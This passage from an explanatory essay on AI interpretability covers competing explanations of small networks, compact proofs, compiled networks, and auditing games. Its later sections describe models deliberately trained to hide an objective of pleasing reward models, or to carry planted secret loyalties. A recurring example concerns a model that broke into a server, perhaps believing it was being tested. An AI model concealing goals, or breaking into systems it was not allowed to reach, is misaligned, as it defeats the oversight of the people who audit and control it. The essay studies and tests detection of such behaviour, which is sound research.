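Interventions don't help us choose between the two explanations. If we run the network on 1 and 0 but hold *h*₂ at 1, the output is 1 − 2 = −1. Both researchers expect this because they accept the same formula. Adding two one-digit binary numbers produces a carry exactly when both digits are 1, so any prediction about "both" is also a prediction about the carry. The training data wouldn't help either if they consisted of the same four rows of numbers.

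Facts about how people use the network are more helpful. An engineer might feed *h*₂ into a second network that adds the next column of digits, and "carry" would explain why she made that connection. If she instead connected the output to a staircase light, so that flipping the switch on either floor turned it on or off, "carry" would explain nothing. If a shop displays the adding machine's output as a bill and customers pay that amount, "addition" is a more useful account than one in terms of logic, though someone could still give the logical one.

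If nobody ever connects the network to anything, there seems to be nothing left to find out. "Both" and "carry" are then two true descriptions of one function, which makes this case less troubling than Quine's. It is also much milder than Putnam's rock, because both readings match what the network would do on every input and under every intervention. The dispute over whether a neuron represents prices or currency words is different because some texts fit only one of the two descriptions.

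#### A third reading

A third researcher says the network checks that "at least one input is on, and not both". She treats *h*₁ as true when it is above 0.5 and false otherwise, so 1 and 2 both count as true.

Researchers can compare her account with the counting account using *interchange interventions*. They copy a hidden value from one run of the network into another and make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

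Suppose we run the network on 1 and 1 but copy in *h*₂ from a run on 0 and 0. The output is 2 − 0 = 2. The third researcher predicts "true", since at least one input is on and "both" has been set to false. If any output above 0.5 counts as true, she is right in all 32 possible swaps, 16 for each hidden value. But if the output has to be exactly 1 to count as true, she is wrong about this swap, while someone who reads *h*₁ as a count correctly predicts 2.

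Whether these two accounts fit equally well depends on how precisely we compare the outputs. Once the researchers agree on the precision, they can use the numbers to settle this dispute, which they can't do for the choice between "both" and "carry".

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how often several explanations of the same network pass the field's tests. They divide interpretability into two strategies. Some researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else, and then interpret its neurons. Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that might carry it out.

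Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that gave perfect answers. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from algorithms and looked for ways to match them to the network's neurons. They tested only two algorithms this way, but both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the neurons.

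Many of the labels depend on the choice of cut-off. In our two-bit network, *h*₁ means "at least one" with a cut-off of 0.5 but "both" with a cut-off of 1.5. The consistency requirement rules out the second label. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ each meant "both", each would be false for two zeros and also for a zero and a one, so they could not explain why the output is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. But in the trained networks, many labels met this requirement. In one circuit, the same neuron could be "or" with a cut-off of 0.777, or "the first but not the second" with a cut-off of 0.987.

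The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

These counts somewhat exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, but the network may contain two copies of it. Their tasks also have only four inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but using more than four gates didn't noticeably reduce it further.

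A larger network had the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which were small enough to search completely. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did. They accept that language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why. A language model has to give sensible answers to far more inputs, which should eliminate many explanations, but it also has far more parts to label, and nobody can try all the combinations.

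### Maps that do the work themselves

In the two-bit network, each idea had its own neuron. When a network spreads its information over many neurons, researchers first need a map that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, in which one entry might stand for "both". They change that entry, then reverse the map to get new activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums.

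Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated. Two of these assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that some setting of the activations produces each possible output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, do the algorithm's calculation itself, and choose activations that produce the required answer.

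A single neuron can show part of the problem. Suppose it computes *h* = *a* + 2*b* from two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A lookup table can map this number to any true-or-false property of the inputs, including "exclusive or". There are 14 such properties, leaving out the ones that are always true or always false. But the neuron only computes a weighted sum, and the table works out the property from that sum.

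If we allow only a single cut-off, we find six of the 14, including "both" and "at least one". This rules out "exclusive or", which seems right. But it also rules out "*a* is on", even though *a* was one of the two ingredients, because "*a* is on" is true for 1 and 3 and false for 0 and 2. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss information that is really there if they restrict the map, but can find anything they like if they don't.

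They tested this on the openly available Pythia language models, using sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. With flexible enough maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues also found that a perfect match required simpler maps as training went on. The complexity of the map may therefore provide evidence about the network even when accuracy provides none. However, they say that researchers have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

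### Dead salmons

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong. The examples here are invented.

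| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample or the settings | A second set of sentences gives a different "deception" direction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The researcher allows only straight directions, but the network stores weekdays in a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two algorithms both pass every interchange intervention |
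| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measurement is about something else | A probe can predict truth, and the researcher reports that the model uses it |

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they score errors. If *q* is a question and *D* measures the difference between the network's answer and the answer that explanation *e* gives, the score of *e* is

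*L*(*e*) = the average of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*) over the chosen questions

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only allowed one with the lowest *L*. If several share the lowest *L*, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to return.

The paper also turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. If *k* of *B* randomly weighted copies of the network score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). If none of 20 copies does as well, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

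For example, the paper trains probes to tell from BERT's activations whether film reviews are positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. As with the sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, much of the information was already in the words.

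Some claims pass the test. Probes can also estimate a place's location from the activations on its name. In a small Pythia model, the initial activations accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, but the trained model did clearly better than the random layers by the last few layers. So training had added information about geography beyond what was in the words.

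These tests address estimation error and many mismatches between measure and claim, but, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, they don't address non-identifiability. Two explanations can fit a trained network equally well even if it outperforms every random copy.

### Simpler maps and shorter explanations

One response is to keep the restriction to linear maps. The analyst chooses this restriction, but the way the network computes supports it. Each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can use anything that a linear map can read in a single step.

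A limit on how complicated the maps can be may still be too strict. With *h* = *a* + 2*b*, later layers could recover *b* as max(0, *h* − 1) − max(0, *h* − 2), and then *a* as *h* − 2*b*. A researcher who allowed only a single cut-off on *h* would wrongly conclude that later layers could not recover *a*. Researchers could reduce this risk by reporting how accuracy changes as they allow more complicated maps, alongside the same results for a random network. Readers could then see how much the results depend on the limit.

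Another response is to prefer the shorter explanation, which makes sense when the alternative is much longer, such as a lookup table for millions of inputs. But Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Length also depends on vocabulary. "Exclusive or" is a single operation if the vocabulary has a word for it, but with only "and", "or" and "not", it takes four operations to say "*a* or *b*, and not both *a* and *b*". So when two explanations are close in length, the analyst's choice of vocabulary can decide which is shorter. A conclusion that would change with another reasonable vocabulary is hard to defend.

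*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an example in which the shortest explanations are incomplete. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two neurons *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The output is still correct if we set just one neuron to 0, so there are two shortest circuits, *A* alone and *B* alone. *A* and *B* have identical roles in the network, so we can't use a general preference for simplicity to choose between them.

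Further interventions decide between the circuits. If *X* is 0 and we set *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes the circuit with only *A*. Only the longer circuit with both neurons survives. We resolved the ambiguity by testing the network further, not by preferring simpler circuits more strongly. The right test is easy to find in a network this small, but finding it may be the hard part in a large one.

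### Matching every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires its intermediate steps to match, and an explanation meets this standard to the extent that the values it gives for each layer are close to the network's activations there.

A table listing the two-bit network's four answers is behaviourally faithful, but it fails the stricter standard because it has no step corresponding to *h*₂. "At least one, and not both" does better, although it describes *h*₁ only as true, whereas the activation could be 1 or 2. Whether this is close enough depends on how much precision we want, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right amount depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than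 someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

A complete record of the network's calculation matches every step, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. So even an analyst who judges explanations by their precision has to decide how much detail to give up for understanding. The analyst can defend that decision by stating the explanation's purpose and showing that the lost detail doesn't matter for it.

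Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that there is a single correct explanation for researchers to aim at. They call it the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons and other things that nobody can see:

1. Trained networks make extraordinarily successful predictions about new data.
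2. This would be a miracle unless their internal structure roughly corresponded to structure in the world.
3. So the network contains something real for an explanation to describe.
4. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it would be another miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.

They conclude that researchers have reason to believe such an explanation, and that the ur-explanation is unique. The first conclusion is reasonable if few explanations could have passed the same tests. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, hundreds passed, so the success of any one of them was unsurprising. But these tests didn't require a match with the actual activations at every layer, and a test that did would probably have eliminated many.

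The four steps support the claim that a successful explanation has captured something real, but they don't show that only one explanation can do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims. They could reply that there is one structure and many good ways to describe it. This is plausible for the two-bit network, where "both" and "carry" describe the same calculation. But then only the calculation is unique, and a claim about meaning includes the words as well.

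### Keeping more than one explanation

Researchers can also accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Engineers use whichever is more convenient, and on this pragmatic view researchers could do the same with explanations of networks.

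The pragmatic view also requires someone to decide which predictions matter. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses requests that mention weapons, and another is that it refuses requests that could lead to injury. They might make the same predictions for every prompt in a company's tests but different ones for a question about poisonous mushrooms. Someone who accepts both because they predict the test results equally well is assuming that the company can ignore questions like the one about mushrooms. That may be fine for a tool that only answers questions about weapons, but not for a public chatbot.

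*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even people who believe a network carries out one particular algorithm need evidence that singles it out. Until they have that evidence, they can at least work out what each explanation that still fits implies for their decision.

The investigators of the break-in have two accounts of what the model thought. Both support restricting the model's network access, so the investigators can recommend that without choosing between the accounts. A clearer test environment would help only if the model believed the server was part of an exercise, so they can't rely on it in the same way.

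## Proofs and planted answers

The checks described so far all need someone to sort texts, choose labels or think of rival explanations. Two others seem to depend less on the analyst's judgment. Researchers can use an explanation to prove something about a network, or they can test their methods on a network that was built to contain a known answer.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running a small network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that researchers who understand how a network works can skip most of this computation and still guarantee a minimum accuracy.

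Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. Their explanation has two steps. The attention module gives more weight to larger numbers, for example about 3.4 times as much to 50 as to 49. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually picks the largest.

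This explanation makes it possible to check far fewer inputs. Suppose the input is 12, 7, 50, 30. The attention module averages what it copies, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on an input if it is right on every simplified version of that input, each containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are fewer than 90,000 ways to choose those numbers.

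| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. The accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because it must assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. The third proof is even shorter and makes more of these assumptions. The last row leaves out a refinement that relies on knowing which parts of the network hardly vary with the input. Without that refinement, the guarantee falls by half.

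A better explanation can shorten a proof by showing which cases need no separate check, or raise the guarantee by reducing how much the proof must assume the worst. Gross and colleagues also found the second effect among proofs of the same length. Some of their proofs replace the network's table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose real scores were closer to that pattern.

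### Two readings of a network that combines rearrangements

Proofs of this kind have helped with a disagreement between two teams, who in 2023 studied the same kind of small network on the same task and came to different conclusions about how it worked. The task was to combine elements of a *group*, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule gives the same result however a series of combinations is bracketed, one element leaves all the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

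The quarter turns of a square form a group with four elements: no turn, one quarter turn, two and three. Making three quarter turns and then two more leaves the square in the same position as making one. We can also write each turn as a *matrix*, a grid of numbers used to calculate where the turn moves any point. Multiplying the matrices for two turns gives the matrix for the combined turn. Mathematicians call this way of assigning matrices to group elements a *representation*, which is a different sense of the word from the one in "this neuron represents prices".

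Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks work with such matrices:

1. The network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the *trace*, is the answer's score.

For a rotation, the trace is twice the cosine of the angle. In the example of three quarter turns followed by two, the right answer is one quarter turn. Undoing it leaves no rotation, so it scores 2. Undoing "no turn" or "two" leaves the square rotated by a quarter turn, so each scores 0. Undoing "three" leaves it rotated by a half turn, so it scores −2. The right answer always has the highest score.

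The disputed networks combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, and the matrices are larger. Chughtai and colleagues supported their reading with interventions on one such network. Their measure of error is about 4.8 for blind guessing and was almost zero for this network. When they removed the part of the activations corresponding to the main product matrix, the error rose to 7.55. When they overwrote the relevant neurons with the exact entries of the product matrices, the error fell by 70%.

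*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case. It found instead that a neuron received nearly the same number for every rearrangement in certain families, such as all those that put object 5 first. These families are called *cosets*.

The simplest example is a neuron whose two inputs are rearrangements, each called *even* or *odd* according to the number of swaps it takes. The neuron receives 1 if the first rearrangement is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. It adds the two numbers and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

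| First input | Second input | Sum | Activation | Combined rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

When this neuron is active, the combined rearrangement must be odd. Other neurons rule out possibilities such as "object 5 ends up first", and ruling out enough of them identifies any of the 120 rearrangements. The even-and-odd neuron is also the trivial case on which the two teams agreed, because 1 and −1 can be treated as single-entry matrices.

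Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted their coset reading. Two rearrangements that share many cosets also tend to get a high trace, so a network that in effect counted shared cosets would produce similar scores. They supported the coset reading with their own interventions. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one input reduced accuracy from 99.99% to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also changed the neurons so that a negative sum became positive instead of zero. Accuracy became perfect and the error fell, which they thought the matrix reading could not explain.

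### Comparing the readings by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network they knew the coset reading could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset reading, but results consistent with the reading were weak evidence for it.

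They proposed a third account that includes much of the first two. The matrices rearrange a small set of points. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the points in the same way. In the simplest complete arrangement, each neuron corresponds to one pair of points, so 25 neurons cover all the pairs. A neuron's inputs are constant on cosets because every rearrangement that sends a given point to the same place produces the same number.

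This account also explains a puzzle left by the matrix reading. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that the first kind can work with five points, while the second needs at least ten. The network therefore needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To turn the account into a proof, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network in which the account holds exactly. The program calculates how far the right answer leads its rivals in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's deviations from this ideal could reduce that lead. Suppose the lead is always 5, and on four inputs the deviations could reduce it by at most 1.2, 3.9, 4.6 and 6.1. The real network must be right on the first three and may be right on the fourth, so the program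 guarantees at least 75% accuracy on these inputs.

The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run gives its lead for every input. Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 trained networks and wrote a second program based on the coset interpretation.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running all 14,400 pairs | 100% |
| Coset reading | 0% |
| Their own account, all networks | 50.4% |
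| Their own account, the 55 networks with no visible departure from it | 91.7% |

Their program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. They learned that their account was incomplete only when the proofs failed. Many of the networks where this happened turned out to lack some of the pairs of points or to have another irregularity that broke the symmetry.

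The 0% is only limited evidence against the coset reading, because Stander and colleagues described individual neurons correctly but left open many details of how the neurons' weights fit together, and the second program had to assume the worst about all of them. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is an informal step. People who favour the coset reading could write a better program. For now, the bounds show that the third account is specific enough to support a guarantee, and they give no comparable support to the coset reading.

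In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved that, under their assumptions, training almost certainly leads each neuron to use a single basic representation, one that can't be split into smaller ones. The theorem covers networks whose neurons square their sums, which makes the mathematics easier, whereas neurons in the disputed networks replace negative sums with zero. The theorem explains a pattern that all three teams had observed, but it doesn't settle how the disputed networks use that pattern.

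### What a proof guarantees

The program that Wu and colleagues wrote receives the network's weights and labels for which points each neuron deals with. They designed it so that its guarantee is true even if the labels are wrong, though a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee uselessly low. So if the program proves that a network is right on at least 95% of pairs, even someone who rejects the whole account of points and matrices has to accept that result.

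Because the proof doesn't depend on the explanation, it is also limited as evidence for it. The guarantee is about weights and answers, and we could have established it by running every pair. The evidence for the explanation comes from how little computation the proof needs, because it would be surprising if labels unrelated to how the network works gave a high guarantee with so little. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats these proofs as a joint test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But any other explanation that led to the same idealised network would pass equally well.

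The words in an explanation may add nothing that a proof can test. In the small network from the previous section, one researcher called a neuron "both" and another called it "carry". Both accept the same formula for it, so they would build the same idealised network and obtain the same guarantee with the same number of operations. A description's structure can improve the proof, as it did with the rearrangements, but proofs don't solve the identifiability problem when two descriptions have the same structure.

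A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. A short program can compute the largest of four numbers or the result of combining two rearrangements. Gross and colleagues say their method could cover any aspect of performance that researchers can formally specify, but nobody has a formal specification of deception. If researchers use a classifier's output as a substitute, they can at best prove that the network's outputs agree with the classifier.

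### Axioms for an explanation's steps

A guarantee of accuracy concerns the final answer. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose conditions for the steps that lead to it. They treat both the network and the explanation as programs with the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. The paper states four axioms that an explanation should satisfy at every step.

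| | From the input up to this step | This step alone |
|---|---|---|
| The translated activations match the explanation's symbols | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| The final output stays the same when the explanation's result replaces the network's | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Each axiom allows an error rate, ε. Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that for every step *i*

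Pr[α(activations after step *i*) = the explanation's symbols after step *i*] ≥ 1 − ε

The axioms about the whole sequence are needed as well as those about single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps goes wrong on 2% of inputs, the sequence could go wrong on as many as 20%. With fifty such steps, it could go wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier study of a network that does modular addition tested single steps but not how their errors accumulate.

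Researchers check these axioms on sampled inputs, so they get an estimate with a margin of error, not a proof. If 3 out of 1,000 inputs violate an axiom, the estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that predicts whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. On their reading, the first part of the network identifies the formula's clauses and the second part tests combinations of values for the variables.

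Once the analyst has fixed the explanation and the two translations, α and γ, counting violations requires no further judgment. But the analyst has to choose new translations for each explanation, and Palumbo and colleagues liken α to a probe. If α is flexible enough, it might do the calculation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this danger with unrestricted maps. Palumbo and colleagues also set aside whether people can understand the explanation, which they consider subjective.

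*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) goes further by measuring an explanation's complexity as well as its faithfulness, and gives conditions under which compressing a model's description leads to more concise explanations. Such a measure would penalise an explanation that hid its complexity in an elaborate translation, if it also counted the translation's length.

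### The size of the networks

Researchers have so far proved useful guarantees mainly for small networks, partly because small errors can add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying three of a network's weight matrices separately, and each simplification introduced only a small error. But they did not know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

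Another difficulty is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The method gave informative bounds for individual blocks of neurons in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. For the model as a whole, the possible errors were too large for any useful guarantee.

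Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a written program on every input in a stated range. If it doesn't, the solver can return an input on which they differ, which needs no interpretation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about attention on one input also holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. Its guarantees become looser as the lists of activations get longer, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points in an early layer of GPT-2.

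These results are far from a proof about a current chatbot. Researchers may become able to prove more, and a company might benefit from a guarantee about one component long before anyone can verify a whole model. The company would still have to specify exactly what that component should do.

### Networks compiled from programs

The second kind of check uses a network whose workings are known in advance. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a programmer might write a program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. Tracr then sets the weights so that the attention modules and neurons carry out the program, without any training. If a researcher examines the network and concludes that it counts vowels, anyone can see from the program that she is wrong.

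Researchers have since used compiled networks to test automatic methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that one project trained a model to recover complete programs from the weights Tracr produces. According to the paper, circuits known by construction are the clearest established source of right answers for methods that try to locate a circuit, because proofs certify how a model or circuit behaves without singling out one correct circuit.

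A method might do well on compiled networks because they are unusually tidy. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place among the activations, whereas training may spread many features over the same neurons. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this problem by compressing compiled networks so that the variables had to share space. Success on the compressed versions is better evidence than success on the originals, but the compressed versions still lack the leftovers and irregularities of a network that learned from data.

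Even here, the known answer is a calculation, not a meaning. If the programmer renames a variable from "is_x" to "is_a_kiss", the network does the same thing. A researcher who recovers the calculation has recovered everything the compiler put there. The name is for human readers, and whether it fits depends on where the input letters come from and what people use the result for.

### The auditing game

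Language models are too complicated for anyone to write as a short program, but their makers can train something into them and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

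The objective was to please *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents reporting that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to indulge some of these preferences and to avoid revealing its objective. The model went on to indulge preferences it had only read about, which is evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of rewarded habits.

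The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts intended to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This result shows that investigators with enough access can discover a planted objective, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the data contained documents that described the odd preferences in plain English. Anyone who found those documents had a strong hint without interpreting any activations.

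Scoring the game also took less interpretation than scoring a description of a neuron, because the organisers had a written account of what they had done. Somebody still had to decide whether a team's report matched that account. "The model tries to please reward models" clearly matches and "the model likes chocolate" clearly doesn't, but "the model is sycophantic" would be borderline, since pleasing the program that scores an answer is different from flattering the person who asked.

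### Many planted behaviours

Testing methods on one model can't show which work in general. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its planted behaviour. The researchers had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded with each.

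The agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful. Besides having relevant evidence, the agent evidently had to recognise its importance and draw the right conclusion from it.

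Success depended heavily on how the makers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues also relied on documents, so the result of their auditing game may not be typical.

### What the makers know

The makers of a planted model know what data they used and can test how the model behaves, but this isn't enough to know what its activations represent. In the auditing game, the model may have learned to please reward models, to match predictions in documents about AI systems, or to follow many separate rules. Any of these could make it add chocolate to a recipe. If a researcher finds a direction and labels it "pleasing reward models", the label could match the makers' description and still be wrong.

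Behavioural tests can narrow the possibilities. The model used preferences that training had not rewarded, which counts against the explanation that it learned separate habits, at least in a simple form. To test whether the model wants high scores or imitates descriptions of AI systems, the makers could give it a document reporting that AI systems tend to do something reward models dislike. The model should avoid the behaviour if it wants high scores and adopt it if it imitates the descriptions. The makers can build a well-supported account this way, but unlike the program behind a compiled network, it rests on experiments and is open to revision.

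Success on planted models may not carry over to objectives that nobody intended. An accidental objective may have developed gradually from many sources, with no set of documents that spells it out. It may also be weaker, or active only in rare situations. Planted models can still expose a bad method, because investigators have little reason to trust a method that misses most planted objectives when it finds none in a model. Success is more informative if the makers plant objectives in several ways and hold some back until the methods are final. But adding more planted models made in the same few ways won't settle the question of construct validity, which is how well scores on planted models measure the ability to find unintended objectives.

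The investigators of the break-in could use planted models to test their method. They might train some copies of the model to treat every server as part of an exercise, and others to recognise real servers and break in anyway. They could confirm the difference by telling each copy plainly that a server was real and watching what it did. If their method then sorted the copies correctly from activations alone, including copies trained in ways it had not been designed for, they would have a reason to apply it to the original model. They would still have to argue that what was in the original model's activations during the break-in resembles what they had planted in one set of copies.

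## Asking a model about its own internals

The investigators could also ask the model what it thought about the server, much as social scientists interview living people. Historians don't have this option with the people who burned a tax office two centuries ago. A language model will usually answer, but its answer is evidence about its activations only if the answer depends on those activations.

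### People who interpret themselves

Taylor gave people's own accounts a special role because he thought that people interpret themselves. In his view, a person first experiences a situation as having some meaning, such as an insult. Her language shapes that experience, and a social scientist then interprets the result. *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* illustrates this with a subordinate's manner towards a superior, which may be deferential, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent. Each of these words gets its meaning from its contrast with the others, and people who learn finer distinctions gain new ways to behave. A clerk who comes to think of his politeness as cringing may no longer be able to be polite in the old way. His description has partly made his behaviour what it is, although he can still be wrong about himself.

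In 1976 the British sociologist Anthony Giddens described a related two-way influence, which he called the *double hermeneutic*. Sociologists interpret people who have already interpreted their own lives, and those people can adopt the sociologists' ideas. For example, couples who know the divorce rate may marry later or sign a prenuptial agreement, which changes the marriages that sociologists then study.

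Taylor's claim only partly applies to a language model, because a model's description of itself can affect what it does next but can't help determine its earlier activations. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so if it writes "this looks like a test", its activations on the following words depend on that sentence. The activations it has already computed stay the same whatever it writes later.

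The double hermeneutic applies more directly here, because models learn to talk about themselves from what people have written about minds and machines. Their training texts include many examples of people introspecting, so a model can produce a convincing description of its thoughts without examining anything.

### Injecting a known pattern

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, the company's Jack Lindsey looked for a way to tell accurate reports from invented ones. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, where he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what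 the thought was about.

Lindsey tried 50 words this way. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported noticing before it wrote the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could work out from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models he tested claimed to notice one. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

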